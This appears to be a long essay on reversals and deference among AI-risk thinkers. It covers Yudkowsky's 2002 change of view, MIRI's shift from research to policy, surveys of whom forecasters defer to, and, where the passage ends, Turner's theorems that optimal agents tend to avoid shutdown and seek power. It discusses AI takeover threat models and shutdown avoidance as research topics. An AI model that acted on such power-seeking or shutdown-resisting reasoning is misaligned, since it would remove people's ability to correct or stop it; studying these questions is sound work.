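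In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky says that he changed his mind when he understood the idea of an optimisation process, which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He had been thinking about two such processes, human intelligence and natural selection. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced a particular outcome without a mind or evolution. With three examples to compare, he saw that they all reliably produce outcomes that would otherwise be very improbable, even though natural selection and the effect in the story have no desires.

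He then applied the idea to AI. A planning system needs a model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a utility function, which scores the predicted results. Suppose a system predicts that one action will produce ten hospitals and no paperclips, and another no hospitals and a million paperclips. With the same predictions, it will choose the first action if its utility function counts hospitals and the second if the function counts paperclips.

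Greater intelligence would improve the system's predictions and give it more actions to choose from, but it would not change what the system maximizes. The paperclip system might know more ethics than any philosopher and use that knowledge only to predict what people will do. It would also have no reason to rewrite its utility function, because it would judge the change by the number of paperclips that resulted, and a system that cared about hospitals would make fewer. Bostrom had drawn a similar distinction in 1998 between knowing what is good and being moved by it.

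Yudkowsky had expected his old design, an AI with no final goal, to look for the right one or shut down. He now saw that becoming more capable was also a goal, and that an AI pursuing it would have had no reason to stop. He concluded that the AI would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run, and wiped out humanity in the process.

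The argument shows that a superintelligence could be indifferent to people, but not that this is likely. Roko, a commenter on the essay, objected that not every mind has a fixed utility function and that there was no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to acquire one. He also warned against forcing human values into a formula just because the formula is simple. Yudkowsky replied that he did not think humans maximise a fixed utility function either. Roko's objection weakens the claim that any advanced AI will defend a fixed goal, but a mind without a fixed goal would not necessarily be moral.

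In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, published on 30 September 2008, Yudkowsky dates the realisation to late 2002. He writes that he had never really believed the project could fail, and that he then knew he had to stop and say, "I'm not ready." He would not write any code for an AI until he was certain it was safe.

The date is approximate. One reader remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that he changed his mind less than four months after finishing "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence". A draft of the paper was online in April 2002, which would put the change in the summer unless he finished the paper later. The institute's next actions fit his account better than its website does. In 2003 it cancelled Flare, a programming language it had begun developing for AI. In May 2004 it sought donors in *The SIAI Voice* (2004) to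 match up to $10,000 towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky, so that he could continue his research on the theory of Friendly AI.

### Who agreed with him

The institute had few followers to convert in 2002. Most people who later took up Yudkowsky's ideas found them through the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, which date from 2006 to 2009, so they learned the new view first and read about the old one as a cautionary tale. Roko thought that most of "the singularity community" had followed Yudkowsky in thinking about optimisation processes. The reader who disputed the date recalled feeling "intense relief" when *Creating Friendly AI* came out, and had evidently wanted the change before Yudkowsky made it. Little of this shows that people gave up a belief because he did.

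Researchers who were trying to build general AI were harder to persuade. One was Shane Legg, who in 2010 co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. In the comments on the September 2008 essay, Legg objected to solving Friendliness before building a powerful AI. He wrote that without a concrete design to study, researchers would probably miss important problems. He also argued that Friendliness would take longer to solve than AI itself, so somebody else would build a powerful AI first.

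Yudkowsky answered that research on Friendly AI was AI research with the unstable designs ruled out, and that "Do the right thing" could not be a module added at the end. He advised Legg to ignore his rivals and the time pressure, because the problem was pass-or-fail and a researcher could be more careful than the competition and still fail.

Legg was unconvinced. He argued that Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to affect the future at all, because it was one of many and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. Most AI researchers he talked to thought that worrying about safety was "nuts", so he preferred a machine that "will only probably kill us" to one whose makers had not considered safety, which he thought almost certainly would. He wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible.

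Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, defended Yudkowsky by comparing the problem to breaking a code. Someone who knows 100 bits of a 150-bit key has 2⁵⁰ possibilities left, or about a million billion. If they work out ten more bits at the last minute, 2⁴⁰ remain, or about a trillion, and one guess is still almost certain to fail. Legg thought that each precaution would lower the risk somewhat, but in Nesov's view precautions achieve almost nothing until researchers understand the whole problem. Much of their disagreement about strategy follows from this, because racing to be the most careful competitor makes sense only if Legg is right.

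Legg's forecast about who would build powerful AI was better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had written that people who went ahead without precise standards would waste much of their time, and that anyone clever enough to be really dangerous would probably come to see the problem as he had. He wrote that there was a limit to how intelligent someone could be and "still be that stupid". A later commenter replied that intelligent people can want different things or work for institutions that push them to take risks. A similar argument had changed Yudkowsky's mind about machines, but he seems not to have applied it to his competitors. DeepMind went on to build some of the world's most capable AI systems without first solving Friendliness. Its success does not show whether partial precautions are enough.

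Ben Goertzel, who also wanted to build general AI, was an early admirer of Yudkowsky. In an endorsement at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*, he called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". He was evidently also the "Ben G" who left a friendly but less admiring comment under the 2008 essay. He wrote that trying to understand AI before writing code was what academics called theoretical research, and he doubted that theory alone would lead to big breakthroughs. But if a practical project such as his own succeeded, he added, it would be good to have people around who had thought deeply about the theory.

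In October 2010 Goertzel, who had by then also served as the institute's director of research, published a blog essay against what he called its "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who built an advanced AI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He complained that nobody had set out the full argument in one place, and reconstructed it in four steps. First, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Second, human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might still go badly wrong. Third, an AI might improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it. Fourth, an AI without provable safety would therefore probably be fatal.

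Goertzel accepted much of the first step but replied that nobody picks minds at random, since engineers would design an AI and teach it among people. He also doubted that human values are so fragile, because they have changed greatly over history. He expected researchers to have time to study early systems before any sudden leap. He thought a proof of safety was probably unattainable, and that people would learn more about machine ethics by building and experimenting with simple AIs.

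Developers later trained their systems on human writing, which supports his reply to the first step. It does not show that values learned this way will survive as the systems become much more capable, which was the institute's worry in the second and third steps. Yudkowsky's reversal removed one reason to build quickly, but Goertzel and Legg had others, so they could keep building without defending the belief that intelligence guarantees morality.

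### The bet on mathematics

The institute's main work has changed several times since then. The table combines its 2024 retrospective with the dates in the timeline.

| Period | Main work |
|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | Designing a self-improving AI and, from about 2001, ways to make it Friendly |
| 2003–2005 | Theory of Friendly AI, on a small budget |
| 2006–2012 | Conferences, blogs and a community interested in rationality and AI risk |
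| 2013–2016 | Mathematical research called "agent foundations" |
| 2017–2020 | New research with much more engineering, mostly unpublished |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for a better plan, with some research continuing |
| 2023 onwards | Policy and public communication, with research third |

The mathematical programme grew out of a problem Yudkowsky had described in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). An AI's designers would have to choose a good goal for it and then ensure that the goal stayed the same while the AI rewrote itself. He thought at the time that the theory of the second task was relatively straightforward, but it turned out to contain a serious obstacle.

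In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem for an AI that acts only after proving that the action is safe. If it builds a successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms, it cannot check every future action in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever those axioms prove is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, rules this out. By the theorem, a system that can prove "if I can prove *P*, then *P* is true" can already prove *P* itself. A system that could prove that conditional for every statement could therefore prove "1 = 2". So an AI with consistent axioms cannot fully trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but each generation would then be able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described some partial ways around the problem.

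Another line of research concerned how an AI should reason about mathematics it has not had time to work out. Before anyone calculates a distant digit of pi, it seems sensible to give each of the ten possibilities a probability of 10%, even though the answer is already fixed. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a method called logical induction, which treats such probabilities as prices in a market. No practical trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. The method is far too slow to run in a real AI, but its inventors wanted to understand what ideal reasoning of this kind would be.

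In 2017 the institute, by then called MIRI, moved its main effort to new projects. Nate Soares, its executive director, explained in 2018 that these projects looked for alternatives to the foundations of ordinary machine learning, so that people could understand how an AI worked from the start. MIRI kept most results private by default in case they helped others build dangerous AI. Donors still gave generously. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, gave $3.75 million in 2017 and in 2020 announced $7.7 million over two years.

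In December 2020 Soares reported that the effort begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. The separate agent foundations programme continued at a smaller scale, and nobody had shown that its theorems were wrong. But because the 2017 effort was secret, outsiders could not see which of its ideas had failed or why. Followers had to rely on Soares's judgement whether they believed in the effort or gave up on it.

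### Policy first

For the next two years MIRI's leaders looked for another plan and became more pessimistic in public, most famously in Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive the year before, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better.

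Bourgon gave two main reasons. First, MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, most of its researchers estimated how long AI would take to match people at a wide range of tasks. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, raised by one answer of 52. Second, the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. A March 2023 article in which Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was *Time* magazine's most-read page for a week. Bourgon still thought policy was very unlikely to work, but that every other plan was even less likely to.

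This was partly a change of strategy, since MIRI's leaders still believed that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone unless its makers solved the alignment problem. But they no longer believed that people like them could solve it before someone built the AI, and that belief had been the reason for the research. The change was therefore also a reversal, judged by how much of the old work still serves a purpose under the new view.

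The call for a moratorium also reversed a position Yudkowsky took in 2001. In *Creating Friendly AI* he called it "implausible to the point of impossibility" that humanity could choose not to develop AI. He wrote that saying "we" should give it up assumes a unity humanity does not have, and he suggested that people who believed it could be given up first try to abolish nuclear weapons as a test. He argued that as computers improved, AI would come within reach of countries that ignored a ban, then of smaller groups, and finally of a lone hacker in a basement. A ban would therefore give the lead to whoever cared least about safety.

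His proposal in *Time* addresses part of this objection. Governments would track AI chip sales, limit the computing power anyone could use for training, and keep lowering the limit as methods became more efficient. The largest systems now need so many chips that a lone hacker could not train one. His older point about unity still applies, because rival governments would have to agree to the plan and enforce it. Bourgon accepted that the difficulties were obvious and said they were why MIRI had preferred technical work for so long.

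One MIRI staff member disagreed with the new order of priorities and added a dissent to the announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that technical work, such as on safety standards, would do more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. In 2024 MIRI set up a technical governance team, which was close to that suggestion. Many readers who replied to the announcement praised it, some for its humility, but one predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from research that might have solved the problem.

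The agent foundations researchers and MIRI parted ways in 2024. Some, including Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, carried on independently. Vanessa Kosoy, whose work MIRI had supported, continued to develop a mathematical theory of how agents learn. Most other alignment researchers had never worked on MIRI's mathematics, and they kept working when MIRI lost hope. The many agendas in Arb Research's 2025 review show that MIRI's pessimism about research had not spread to the whole field.

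MIRI's turn towards policy is harder to assess. Many other people became more concerned about AI in 2023, and they had seen the same new models as Yudkowsky and Bourgon. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, spoke publicly about the danger that year, and Bourgon named their statements among the causes of the shift in opinion. MIRI may have led some people towards policy, but it was also responding to an audience that had already begun to listen.

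MIRI has stayed on its new course. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues to general readers for stopping the development of superintelligent AI. In January 2000 Yudkowsky had wanted his supporters to oppose or evade any regulation of AI, but the institute he helped to found that July now works mainly to bring regulation about and has been spending its savings to do so. According to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, MIRI took in $1.53 million in 2024 and spent $6.51 million. It had $16.5 million in assets and owed $1.25 million, so at that rate its money would last until about the end of 2027 unless donations rose.

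## Surveys and forum records on deference in the AI-risk community

When MIRI's leaders announced that they had lost hope in technical research, most people who heard could not check the unpublished work behind that judgment. How much such an announcement changes a community's beliefs depends on how many people defer to the speaker and how heavily.

Suppose a reader estimates a risk by giving 20% weight to a founder's estimate, 50% to colleagues' estimates and 30% to their own reading. If the founder's estimate falls from 90% to 10%, the reader's falls by 0.2 × 80, or 16 percentage points. If the colleagues also give the founder 20% weight and their estimates fall by 16 points, the reader's falls by another 0.5 × 16, or 8 points. A third of the reader's 24-point drop then comes through colleagues who may never have mentioned the founder.

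### Whom people said they deferred to

Nobody has measured these weights for people who worry about AI risk. The nearest thing is Clarke's October 2022 survey of 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, reported in *Deference on AI timelines* (2023). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members work on AI risk. Clarke asked respondents whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, such as matching people at most kinds of work.

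Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Each of these answers came up at least twice as often as any other. The next four were the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them. Clarke also scored the answers by giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, which changed the order slightly but left the same groups.

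On this evidence, Cotra would have directly influenced more people by changing her mind about timelines than Yudkowsky would have. But Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views relied on similar arguments, so someone who named all three might have had little more than one independent source.

The same cluster included "Bioanchors", Cotra's report forecasting AI from comparisons with biology, which some respondents named instead of a person. By then Cotra's own forecast was earlier than the report's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives 2052 as the median date from the biological anchors model and 2040 as Cotra's own median in 2022. A reader who deferred to the report would therefore expect advanced AI twelve years later than one who deferred to Cotra. Trainees in Helen Marsh's society are in a similar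 position, because they still learn from her first book.

Anyone could take the survey, so the respondents may not resemble other forum users, let alone everyone who makes decisions based on AI timelines. Clarke was surprised by how many people named themselves and suspected that some did so because having an independent view is "cool". A commenter suggested that the survey only showed whom people *claim* to defer to. Clarke also suspected that some of the less prominent people respondents named were deferring to the prominent ones, which would make the community more dependent on a few people than the totals indicate.

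Respondents may also not know how much they defer. Clarke had posted *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that October, and a commenter on the post argued that people who hear a forecast with technical reasons often think the reasons persuaded them, when the reasons only gave them an excuse to trust the speaker. Clarke admitted doing this often.

The answers also don't show how dangerous people think AI is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of catastrophe from several of the people in Clarke's survey: over 95% for Yudkowsky, 50% for Karnofsky and 46% for Christiano. These estimates come from secondary sources and are not all based on the same definition of catastrophe, but a follower's estimate could plausibly double or halve depending on whom they trusted. Nobody seems to have repeated Clarke's survey, so it is unclear whether the same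 people would come first today.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In his "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity had almost no chance of surviving advanced AI and could only try to die with dignity. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought the stir it caused showed how much people deferred to Yudkowsky. The post contained no significant new arguments, and Garfinkel could not imagine it having nearly as large an effect if anyone else had written it.

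The stir is suggestive, but nobody surveyed readers before and after, so it doesn't establish that they changed their beliefs. Some may have kept their own estimates but been upset that a well-known person had despaired. Those who did revise their estimates might have had good reason, because Yudkowsky knew how MIRI's unpublished research had gone, and his pessimism was evidence about work that outsiders could not see.

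Garfinkel worried that new members of the community were especially likely to adopt Yudkowsky's estimate, directly or through other people. In June he argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He took the risk seriously, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

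His evidence was a series of confident predictions by Yudkowsky. In 1999, Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology would wipe out humanity and expected the technology to arrive by 2010. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement using a new insight to write an AI that could rewrite itself. Hanson thought he was underrating computing power and data, and developers have since needed vast amounts of both.

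Garfinkel also wrote that Yudkowsky, when pressed in that debate, thought economic output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. This example is weaker than it sounds, because in the passage Garfinkel quotes in a footnote, Yudkowsky says the figure "doesn't sound right" except at the very end, once the AI has nanotechnology, and allows some number of years for earlier stages.

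Other examples depended on how good one thinks Yudkowsky's arguments were. Yudkowsky recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when Garfinkel thought the case for it still had large gaps. By 2016 Yudkowsky was emphasising "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency rules acts as if maximising some quantity. Critics such as the alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that the theorem implies little about how a real AI will behave.

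Yudkowsky had already written at length about his early mistakes. But Garfinkel argued that those essays explain why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about alignment, and do not discuss his habit of making dramatic forecasts with too much confidence. If Garfinkel is right, followers can learn from the essays that Yudkowsky was wrong to think that intelligence brings morality, but not how far to trust his dates and probabilities.

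Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" in a section heading and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He needed the caveat because a list of mistakes cannot show how often someone is right, or whether other people would have done better. In a footnote, he mentioned that Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to build AI from hand-written facts that now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel had planned to argue that a dramatic, overconfident belief guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career, but decided he could not defend so broad a claim. After the discussion, he conceded that he had not done enough to support his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky deserves, and said he might drop the example about coherence arguments.

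### What the replies disputed

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident but thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that few other people had a similar list of failed predictions because few had made any large claims, and that anyone who makes such claims in a new field should be expected to get some wrong. He thought that deference mainly helps people choose which ideas to take seriously, and that by this standard Yudkowsky deserved more of it than almost anyone. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and giving reliable probabilities are separate skills. He said the community already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the risk was closer to 5% or 99%.

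Ngo also said that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and that this was better evidence than anything in Garfinkel's post. The shift is good evidence only if they moved because they had examined the arguments. If many of them moved because they trusted Yudkowsky, or people who trusted him, their agreement is not independent evidence for his views.

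People may also have joined because they already found such ideas plausible. In the discussion of *Ingroup deference*, one forum user suggested moving back towards outsiders' views on questions where effective altruists' beliefs had been unusual from the start. Another replied that the community might have been right from the start, since ideas that once sounded like science fiction kept coming true. Deciding between these views would require knowing what members believed before they joined, which nobody seems to have recorded.

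Ngo and Shah then argued about how much the choice of whom to trust matters in practice. Ngo imagined a funder considering an organisation whose value depends on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims. Yudkowsky gives them a 90% chance and other researchers 10%. A funder who treats him as one researcher among many will use about 10%. One who halves his 90% to correct for overconfidence, then gives the result a weight of 30%, will use

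(0.3 × 45%) + (0.7 × 10%) = 20.5%

The organisation looks about twice as valuable, and Ngo thought a factor of two should rarely decide a grant when so much else is uncertain.

Shah replied that the factor can be much larger, because work to prevent a pandemic from wiping out humanity matters only if AI does not do so first. If the chance of doom from AI is 50%, the work keeps half its value. If the chance is 99.99%, which Shah had heard second-hand was Yudkowsky's estimate, the work keeps a ten-thousandth of its value, 5,000 times less than at 50%. Other commenters guessed that Yudkowsky's overall estimate was about 95%, which would make the difference tenfold.

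Ngo objected that Shah was adopting Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger without his other views. Yudkowsky also thought that giving more money to alignment research would achieve very little, so a funder who adopted his estimate should take that into account. Ngo preferred to divide the resources among coherent outlooks and use each share according to that outlook. Shah accepted that this was reasonable but pointed out that the size of each share still matters, since cutting one from 50% to 30% redirects a fifth of the budget.

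Ngo's approach works better when a founder changes plans without changing their estimate of the risk. When MIRI shifted from research to policy, its leaders thought AI was about as dangerous as before. A funder who had copied only their probability of doom would have changed nothing, while one who had allocated part of the budget according to their whole outlook would have moved that part to policy.

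### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence of success. People who would later call themselves effective altruists soon told Karnofsky about Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, and in 2012 he published a long critique of the institute. He recounts what happened next in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he announced in September 2016 in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016).

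One of his objections in 2012 was that the institute assumed future AI would be an "agent", which acts on its own, when it might be a "tool". A tool is like a navigation app, which displays the best route but leaves the driving to the user. His other main objection was that hardly anyone with relevant expertise had endorsed the institute's arguments. He inferred that the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state, and guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of them.

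Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet people who worked in AI. Their colleagues mostly had no interest in the institute's concerns, or feared looking unserious, but did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing them. In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose arguments Karnofsky considered very similar to the institute's. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it got a good deal of praise. The AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was an alignment problem, and none of the critics Karnofsky read used his distinction between tools and agents. Reports from a conference in early 2015 convinced him that there were no hidden counterarguments.

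He also learned more about machine learning. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for actions that lead to good results, which seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. He had also expected that people would be able to see how such systems worked inside, but this now seemed very hard.

In 2012, Karnofsky had therefore been deferring to experts who had said almost nothing, and he changed his mind mainly when he found out why they were silent. He concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise, and decided to be slower to count a lack of endorsements against an idea. Garfinkel trusted Karnofsky's judgement more because of this kind of written self-examination.

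Funding soon followed. In 2015 Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, helped to fund a round of research grants on AI safety and commissioned a survey of the field. In 2016 Karnofsky called AI risk an outstanding opportunity for donors, and the following year Open Philanthropy was giving millions of dollars to MIRI, the organisation he had criticised. Open Philanthropy's recommended grants for all causes first passed $100 million in 2016, according to a talk at its research event (2017). That total excludes GiveWell's top charities, which the same donors continued to support. Karnofsky's new view added to the old programme without replacing it, and GiveWell's supporters did not have to choose between them.

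Open Philanthropy had deliberately given a few people, including Karnofsky, a large say over its grants. His change of mind could therefore alter what other people worked on even if it persuaded none of them. None of the founders of scientific theories in the earlier cases had this power. When E. O. Wilson published against inclusive fitness, biologists who disagreed with him kept their jobs and grants.

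Karnofsky's effect on what effective altruists believed is harder to isolate. By October 2022, he and two people in the same cluster were among the five people Clarke's respondents named most often. But others had also read *Superintelligence*, and Karnofsky worried in 2015 that whatever had convinced him had convinced them too, so that AI risk no longer needed his money. Effective altruists had also influenced him, since he had become readier to trust arguments they found convincing, so those who then treated his support as independent confirmation would have been counting some of their own opinions twice.

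### Hinton and the surveys of AI researchers

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, famous for his research on neural networks, announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the technology's dangers, and said that AI might surpass people much sooner than he had thought. One of the most respected people in a large field had suddenly and publicly changed his mind, though he did not reverse a core claim, since he did not renounce neural networks. Grace and colleagues happened to survey the field before and after his announcement.

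The surveys went to researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, first between June and August 2022 and again in October 2023. "Extremely bad" in the table means an outcome such as human extinction.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who took part | 738 | 2,778 |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 |
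| Year by which all occupations have a 50% chance of being fully automatable | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 14% | 9% |
| Share who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance | 48% | 38% |
| Share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 68% | 70% |

Researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner, but their estimates of its danger stayed level or fell. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which they gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved by only one year. It then moved thirteen years closer. If the field had deferred heavily to Hinton, estimates of the danger should have risen too.

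OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys, and that could explain the earlier dates even if Hinton had no influence. Researchers had used the new systems and could see for themselves that progress was fast. The figures on danger are more informative because they moved in the opposite direction to his view. Even so, Hinton may have raised some people's estimates while experience with ChatGPT lowered others'. Two widely publicised open letters about AI risk also appeared in 2023, so even if estimates had risen, the surveys could not have separated his influence from that of the letters.

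The researchers who answered in 2023 were mostly different from those who answered in 2022, and came from six publication venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues found similar opinions at the new and old venues, so this probably does not explain the results. Question wording matters more. In 2023, people asked to name the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away on average, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The surveys combined both versions each time, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single date.

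AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, reports in its *FAQ* (2025) that about 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023 took part. Respondents who had thought only a little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as for all respondents. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that activists did not inflate the result. It also suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion for Hinton to change, and chose a small round number to show that they thought the risk was not zero.

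AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". A panel that answers more often would be better for studying the next change of mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), describes a panel of AI scientists, economists and skilled forecasters who answer questions every month. If a prominent researcher recanted between two rounds, the institute could compare panellists who had heard the news with those who had not, before many other events intervened.

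### Arguments that changed without an announcement

The case for worrying about AI has changed since *Superintelligence*, often without anyone saying that they had dropped part of it. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, points out that the book's conclusion that catastrophe is likely depends on a sudden jump in AI's abilities, which would remove two protections that gradual progress offers. If progress were gradual, several systems would have similar strength, so no single one could overpower the rest. Weaker systems would also try to deceive people and get caught, which would warn developers and let them learn by trial and error.

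By 2019 other arguments had become prominent. Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the assumption of a sudden jump but still thought that if developers deployed misaligned systems throughout the economy, human values would gradually lose their influence over the future. Others worried that criminals or dictators would misuse AI, or that AI would make war between great powers more likely. Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed, and that it was often unclear which one motivated a given person.

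Ngo had noticed something similar at a conference that January. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo, 2019), he counted at least six separate reasons for working on the problem. He warned that if a field's reasons change but its conclusion stays the same, its members may be looking for support for what they already want to believe. But he added that opponents of nuclear weapons in the 1930s might have had equally varied reasons and would have been right to worry.

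An early advocate of AI safety replied that many of the supposedly new arguments had existed from the beginning but had received less attention. Ngo then offered three explanations: newcomers had joined because of the old arguments and then rejected them, some of the original advocates had changed their minds, or people had misunderstood what the advocates thought was important. He doubted that any one of these explained most of the change. Only the second would involve founders changing their minds, and Ngo did not name any who had done so.

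This only partly resembles silent dropping. Christiano and Grace had argued publicly for a more gradual picture, and critics of coherence arguments had published their objections before Garfinkel observed in 2022 that people seldom used those arguments any more. Some researchers also kept the older view. When Garfinkel wrote that many in the field no longer found arguments for a sudden jump compelling, a commenter objected that gradual progress was "very far from consensus". Splitting may be a better description of what happened to the claim about a sudden jump.

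All of this evidence comes from people's impressions of what their colleagues were saying. A more reliable test would be to sample introductions to AI risk from each year since 2008, record which premises each one uses, and check whether authors who stopped using a premise ever explained why. The explanations matter because Ngo, for example, later decided that several of his six reasons were aspects of one argument, so a simple count would have exaggerated how much the field's list of reasons had grown.

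### Ways to keep track of deference

Some forum users give two estimates, one based on their own understanding and one that also accounts for other people's views. In a footnote on the forum page *Broad timelines*, one forecaster says they usually report something close to the first, to avoid "deference cascades", in which people defer to others who are themselves deferring.

Recording both estimates would also help after a reversal. Suppose a researcher's own estimate of a risk is 10%, a founder's is 50%, and the researcher weights them equally to get 30%. If the founder's estimate falls to 10%, the researcher can recalculate and get 10%. Someone who recorded only "30%" can't tell how much of it came from the founder. Separating the two is hard in practice, and the forecaster admits that his or her own view comes partly from talking to many other people.

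In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke suggests that people who lack time to study the question should say whose forecast they are using, and how, instead of just giving a date. One forum user recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people said AI would soon reach a certain level and, when asked why, said that smart people they trusted had told them so. If they had named their sources, listeners could have checked whether there were a dozen or only one. Naming sources would also show who needs to hear when a source changes position.

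A third practice is to label texts whose authors no longer agree with them. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) puts a note on its old posts saying that "some content may be outdated". The same note appears on Karnofsky's 2016 announcement that he had changed his mind, so readers cannot tell from the note whether he has changed it again. Yudkowsky disavows everything he wrote before 2003, without separating the claims he now rejects from those he would still defend. Ngo's note at the top of his 2019 post is more useful because it lists the arguments he has merged, identifies the one he no longer considers a problem for AI safety, and links to the report that replaced them.

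## Alignment research agendas questioned by the people who built them

Alex Turner and Neel Nanda both lost confidence in research that had made them known in AI safety, and publicly explained why while others were still building on it. Turner proved theorems about when an AI would avoid letting anyone switch it off. Nanda helped found mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks by studying the numbers inside them. Anyone can check Turner's proofs and repeat many of the experiments that changed Nanda's mind, whereas outsiders could not examine most of the research that MIRI gave up in 2020.

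### Why optimal agents avoid shutdown

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would all try to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help achieve almost any goal. Sceptics replied that believers were projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, tried to settle the question mathematically. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studied Markov decision processes, simple models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns each state a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy would collect more reward.

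Suppose a robot stands in a hallway. It can switch itself off permanently, or enter a workshop and from there settle permanently in one of three rooms. Each of these four end states gets a random reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. If the robot cares only about its average reward in the long run, it should choose the end state with the highest reward. Each is equally likely to have it, so shutting down is the best choice only one time in four. With 999 rooms, the robot would do best to avoid shutdown 99.9% of the time. This happens without any fear of death or any reward for survival as such.

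Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve many different goals. They measured it by averaging, over all the reward functions, how well an optimal agent could do from a given state:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the current state, and *V*(*s*) is the total reward an optimal policy collects from that state onwards. γ, between 0 and 1, is how much each step counts compared with the step before. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the current state's reward, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

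If all rewards between 0 and 1 are equally likely, a robot that is off has a power of 1/2, the average value of the single random reward it collects forever. In the workshop it can choose the best of three random rewards, which averages 3/4. Entering the workshop therefore gives the robot more power than switching off, and it is also the best choice three times in four.

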